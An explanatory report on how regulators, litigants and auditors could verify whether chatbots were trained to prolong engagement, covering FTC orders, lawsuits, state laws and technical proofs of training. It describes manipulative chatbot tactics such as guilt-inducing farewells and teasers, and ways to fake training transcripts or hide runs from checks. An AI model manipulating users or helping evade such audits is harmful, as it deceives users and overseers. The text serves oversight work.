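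Internal documents settled this kind of question for Facebook's news feed. In 2021, the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed documents showing that, from 2017, the formula for ranking posts had counted an emoji reaction as five times as valuable as a like. The company had reasoned that posts with many reactions kept people engaged. Users could see that their feeds had become angrier, but they could not have worked out the weighting or the reason for it from the posts. A chatbot's records might be harder to interpret, because a learned reward model has no line of code that sets the value of a behavior such as asking a follow-up question.

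### The FTC's 2025 orders

In September 2025, the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to provide information about their chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Chai Research, which had published its method for rewarding longer conversations, was not among them. The commissioners voted 3–0 to issue the orders, using the agency's power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose.

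The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) defines a companion product broadly enough to include a general assistant that offers educational advice. Several of its questions bear directly on engagement optimisation. Each company has to provide:

- its plans to "materially increase the frequency or duration of User chat sessions";
- any features or practices that were designed to have this effect, that did have it, or that probably would;
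- the data behind any model it developed, and how it trained and fine-tuned the model;
- the main metrics and thresholds it used to decide whether a version met its standards for deployment, and the job titles of the people who approved it;
- its research on what affects the frequency or duration of chats, including A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users.

The second question covers effects as well as intentions, so a company couldn't leave out a successful feature by saying it had built the feature for another purpose. The last two questions could reveal selection after training. The answers cover the period from January 2022, except for some questions that have no time limit. A company official has to swear to the answers. The order also counts work messages on employees' own devices as documents.

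For most questions, however, a company only has to produce documents "sufficient to show" its answer, which may be far fewer than all the relevant ones. The questions don't name reward models, preference data or annotator instructions. A company could describe its reinforcement learning as training for helpfulness, as many technical reports do, and the FTC would then have to ask what the helpfulness score rewarded.

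The public may learn little from the answers. The FTC can report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymously, and it does not appear to have published any findings by December 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports more recent demands from the agency, which are separate from the companion-chatbot study.

### Evidence from lawsuits

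People who sue a company can also obtain its records. In American lawsuits, a process called discovery lets each side require the other to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. A plaintiff who claims that a chatbot's design caused harm has good reason to ask for reward code and launch criteria. But courts often let companies keep such material confidential, and many cases settle before trial.

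A lawsuit can settle before a court decides what a company trained its model to do, as happened in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son's suicide, alleging negligence and dangerous design. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* reports that the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed in May 2025 and rejected the argument that free speech law protected the chatbot's output. The companies agreed to settle before trial in January 2026, on undisclosed terms that included new safety features for users under 18.

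Six days after the settlement order, a lawyer at Garcia's firm asked the FTC for internal records on chatbots and harm to children, including its communications with Character Technologies and Alphabet. Law Street Media interprets the request as preparation for future cases. If the request succeeds, it could make some of the FTC's evidence public sooner than an official report would, although confidentiality rules may limit what the agency releases.

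In August 2026, Meta also settled with nearly all US states, which had claimed that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. It agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years and to limit teenagers' use of both platforms, according to *California enacts new curbs on social media for children*, a Reuters story in The Standard. The size of the settlement suggests that Meta took the claims seriously, but the settlement doesn't establish how the company trained or tuned any particular system.

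### What the state laws regulate

Laws on engagement can regulate a company's purpose, its chatbot's behaviour or the time people spend with the chatbot, and each requires different evidence. Washington and Oregon passed laws on companion chatbots in March 2026, and both take effect on 1 January 2027 (Mayer Brown, 2026). California passed one in 2025 and replaced its rules for minors with stricter ones in September 2026.

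| Law | Wording | What the clause regulates |
|---|---|---|
| Washington HB 2225 | "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" | Behaviour and its purpose |
| Washington HB 2225 | "Simulating feelings of emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when a user wants to leave | Behaviour |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Rewards or affirmations "with the purpose of reinforcing behavior or maximizing the time" a user spends | Behaviour and its purpose |
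| California SB 243, July 2025 draft | "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates" | Behaviour |
| California SB 243, as enacted | No clause on engagement | Reminders and safety procedures |
| California SB 1119 | "Discouraging the child from taking breaks or suggesting the child needs to return frequently" | Behaviour |
| California SB 1119 | Default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day | Time spent |

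None of these clauses regulates the training objective. A company could train a model on session length and comply with most of them if the finished chatbot behaved properly with children and stopped after an hour, while a model trained only for warmth could still break them.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires chatbot operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" when they know a user is a minor or direct the chatbot at minors. A transcript would be enough to show that a chatbot claimed to feel abandoned when a teenager said goodbye, but showing that its praise was "designed to" prolong use would be harder and might require the reward code or employees' messages.

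The list in the Washington law may also not cover the most effective technique in the farewell experiments, a teaser about something the user would want to know. A teaser doesn't simulate distress or guilt. It might count as a statement designed to discourage taking breaks, but that again depends on its purpose. The list is not exhaustive, but the general definition covers only techniques that create or prolong "an emotional relationship", and making a user curious about a travel tip might not do that.

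The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) mixes the two approaches as well. It covers users whom an operator has reason to believe are minors. Someone enforcing its clause on rewards would have to prove a purpose, whereas its clause on guilt-inducing replies to a goodbye describes behaviour. The bill also requires reasonable measures to stop a companion from materially misrepresenting its "training data". If a chatbot told a teenager that it had never been trained on users' conversations, checking that claim would require the developer's records. The law lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so they could seek those records through discovery.

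The July 2025 draft of California's companion chatbot bill, described in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), would have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. It would have applied to users of all ages and required regular independent audits. The enacted law, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), contains neither the engagement clause nor the audits. According to a later analysis for the California Legislature, amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some of its supporters. In *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis warned companies that, because the state laws differ, complying with California's would not be enough in Washington or Oregon.

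That comparison is now out of date. SB 1119 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026) requires reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from using flattery "disproportionate to the context" with a child, or from claiming a special relationship with the child. Unlike Washington's clause on praise, this requirement doesn't mention design or purpose, so a prosecutor could rely on transcripts. The time limits are simpler still, because only a parent can change them and they apply however the developer trained the model. Most of the requirements begin on 1 July 2027, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026).

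One clause in SB 1119 comes closer to regulating a training signal. An operator may use a child's personal information from the chatbot for only a few purposes, such as providing the service the child requested or protecting users' safety. Training a reward model on children's session lengths would be hard to justify as necessary for either, although an operator might argue that training maintains the service. The clause restricts the source of the data, so it would not cover the same reward learned from adults' sessions.

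SB 1119 also brings back independent audits, with the first due by 2029. Auditors can see all documents reasonably necessary for checking compliance, though a company can restrict note-taking and require them to read the documents on its premises. The state's attorney general can demand an audit report for cause but must keep it confidential. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which may exclude many companion apps.

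Training records could matter even when a clause covers only behaviour. All three states ask for "reasonable measures" rather than perfect results, so a few bad replies might not prove a violation. But if the records showed that the company had rewarded session length, it would struggle to argue that it took reasonable measures to prevent clinginess. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* explains that users in Washington can bring such a claim themselves.

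### Proofs of how a model was trained

Legal powers give an inspector access to records, but the records could still be false or incomplete. Technical proofs are meant to include the weights themselves in the check. They are based on the idea that somebody with the same starting weights, data and code should be able to repeat the training computation and get nearly the same result.

| Method | What the developer provides | What the checker does | Main cost or assumption |
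|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of learning | Settings, data in order and regular checkpoints | Repeats parts of the training and compares the weights | Computing time and access to secret data |
| Proof of training data | The same kind of record, with a random seed fixed in advance | Tests whether checkpoints show signs of the listed data | Access to data and checkpoints |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Hashes of secret inputs and a mathematical proof | Verifies the proof without repeating the training | Much more computation for the developer |
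| Hardware attestation | A signed statement from the chip that ran the code | Verifies the signature | Trust in the chip's maker and its security |

Proof of learning began as a way to show who owned a model, since only the original trainer should have a full record of the training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) examines whether regulators could use such records to enforce rules on large training runs. The record, or transcript, contains the training settings, the sequence of data and the checkpoints saved every $k$ steps ($W_0, W_k, W_{2k}, \ldots$). A checker can start from one checkpoint, train on the listed data for $k$ steps and see whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. Small differences are normal because chips round numbers slightly differently.

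Repeating everything would cost as much as the original training, so checkers would have to take samples. If a fraction $f$ of the stretches between checkpoints is false and the checker repeats $m$ of them at random, the chance of missing every false one is about

$$(1-f)^m$$

If 100 of a transcript's 1,000 stretches were false, 30 random checks would miss all of them about 4% of the time. If the developer had hidden a short round of engagement training in a single stretch, 30 checks would find it only 3% of the time. A checker worried about engagement would do better to concentrate on post-training than to sample evenly from the whole transcript, which is mostly pretraining.

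Rerunning even a small sample of a training run can take a lot of computation. Repeating 1% of Ai2's extended reinforcement learning run for Olmo 3.1 would take about 1,130 GPU-hours, or five hours on the original hardware. Saved checkpoints also take up a lot of storage. At two bytes per weight, 1,000 checkpoints of a model with 70 billion weights would fill 140 terabytes, not counting the extra numbers that the training algorithm needs to resume.

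A developer might also invent a transcript that leads to the right weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes two defences. In the first, the developer commits in advance to a random seed, the number from which a computer generates the random choices made in training. The developer then cannot choose a seed afterwards to make a false transcript work. The second defence uses the fact that a model predicts an example unusually well for a short time after training on it. A checker can therefore test whether a checkpoint predicts the data the transcript lists just before it better than similar data held back from training.

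If a developer claims that one stretch of training used ordinary farewells, when it really used conversations chosen because they kept people talking, the next checkpoint should show little of the advantage on those farewells that training on them would produce. Choi and colleagues found that their procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including all the known attacks on proofs of learning. That is good evidence that the procedures detect existing methods of faking a training transcript, but it doesn't show that they would catch every new one.

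These checks still require the developer to show its data to somebody. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. The developer publishes hashes of the data and of the starting and final weights, then produces a proof that running the agreed training code on that data turns the starting weights into the final ones. The checker can verify the proof with far less computation than the training took, but producing it takes far more, because the developer has to express every multiplication and addition in a form that the cryptography can handle.

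In hardware attestation, a secret key built into the chip signs a statement listing the program that ran and the hashes of the files it used. The checker verifies the signature instead of repeating any of the training. This adds much less computation, but a manufacturer's mistake or a stolen key could make a false statement look genuine.

None of these methods by itself shows that the developer has disclosed every training run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that chips record snapshots of the weights during large runs and that the developer then account for each snapshot with a transcript. A developer could then no longer hide a run just by leaving out its files, provided that the run used monitored chips and was large enough to come under the rules. A short round of fine-tuning on engagement data might need so little computing that it could be done on unmonitored chips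 and fall below the size threshold.

Reinforcement learning is harder to check than training on a fixed set of text, because the model generates much of its own training material. The transcript has to include each reply, the random choices behind it and the score it received. A checker can rerun a reward model to confirm the scores it gave, but has to rely on the log when a score came from a live user sending another message, because that event can't be repeated.

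### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof can establish that particular code and data produced particular weights, so it can settle some narrow claims, such as whether the reward code for a disclosed run read a file of session lengths. It can't establish what a learned reward model favours. A developer could prove that it trained its reward model on a listed set of preference pairs and used the model correctly, but those pairs could still reward something unintended, as Olmo's public data did. To detect that, someone would have to analyse the pairs or test the reward model on new replies.

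The proof also doesn't show why the developer released one version over another. A company that picked the best of five versions by user retention could produce a flawless proof for each. Before the retention test, the company could register the hashes of all five versions and a rule for choosing between them. An inspector could then apply the rule to the test results and check that the released weights match the version it selects. The company could still run an unregistered test first, so the inspector would also need access to its experiment logs and the right to question employees.

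### Checking which model a service runs

Evidence about a set of weights applies to an online service only if the service runs those weights. Meta's Llama 4 release showed that a company can use one name for different versions. If the weights are open, an inspector can check whether the service runs them by sending the same prompts to the service and to a local copy and comparing the replies, which is often called model equality testing.

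As a simple example, suppose the local copy ends its replies to a certain prompt with a question half the time. Let $p_0$ be that rate and $p_1$ the rate for whatever model the service really runs. To detect the difference 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the inspector needs about

$$n = \left( \frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0} \right)^2$$

replies from the service. If the other model asks a question 40% of the time, this comes to 194 replies. If the rate is 48%, as it might be for a compressed copy of the same model, the inspector needs about 4,900. A test that compares the full text of replies can need fewer, because it uses more of the information in each one. An inspector who repeated the test every week would also have to allow for two or three false alarms a year.

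Replies can differ even when the weights are the same, because of a hidden system prompt, a different sampling setting or a filter, like the one that probably caused Kimi K2.6's refusals on Moonshot's service. The inspector should therefore match the settings as closely as possible and, if the service allows it, send text without the app's instructions.

Outsiders have no local copy of a closed model to compare with the deployed service. They can check whether the service has changed since last month, but not whether it runs the version that the company showed to an auditor. The auditor could keep replies from the inspected version for later comparison, or the company could use hardware attestation to show which weights its servers had loaded. Either check would have to cover ordinary users' accounts, because a company can serve different versions to different users, as OpenAI did when it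 tested candidates for its April 2025 update.
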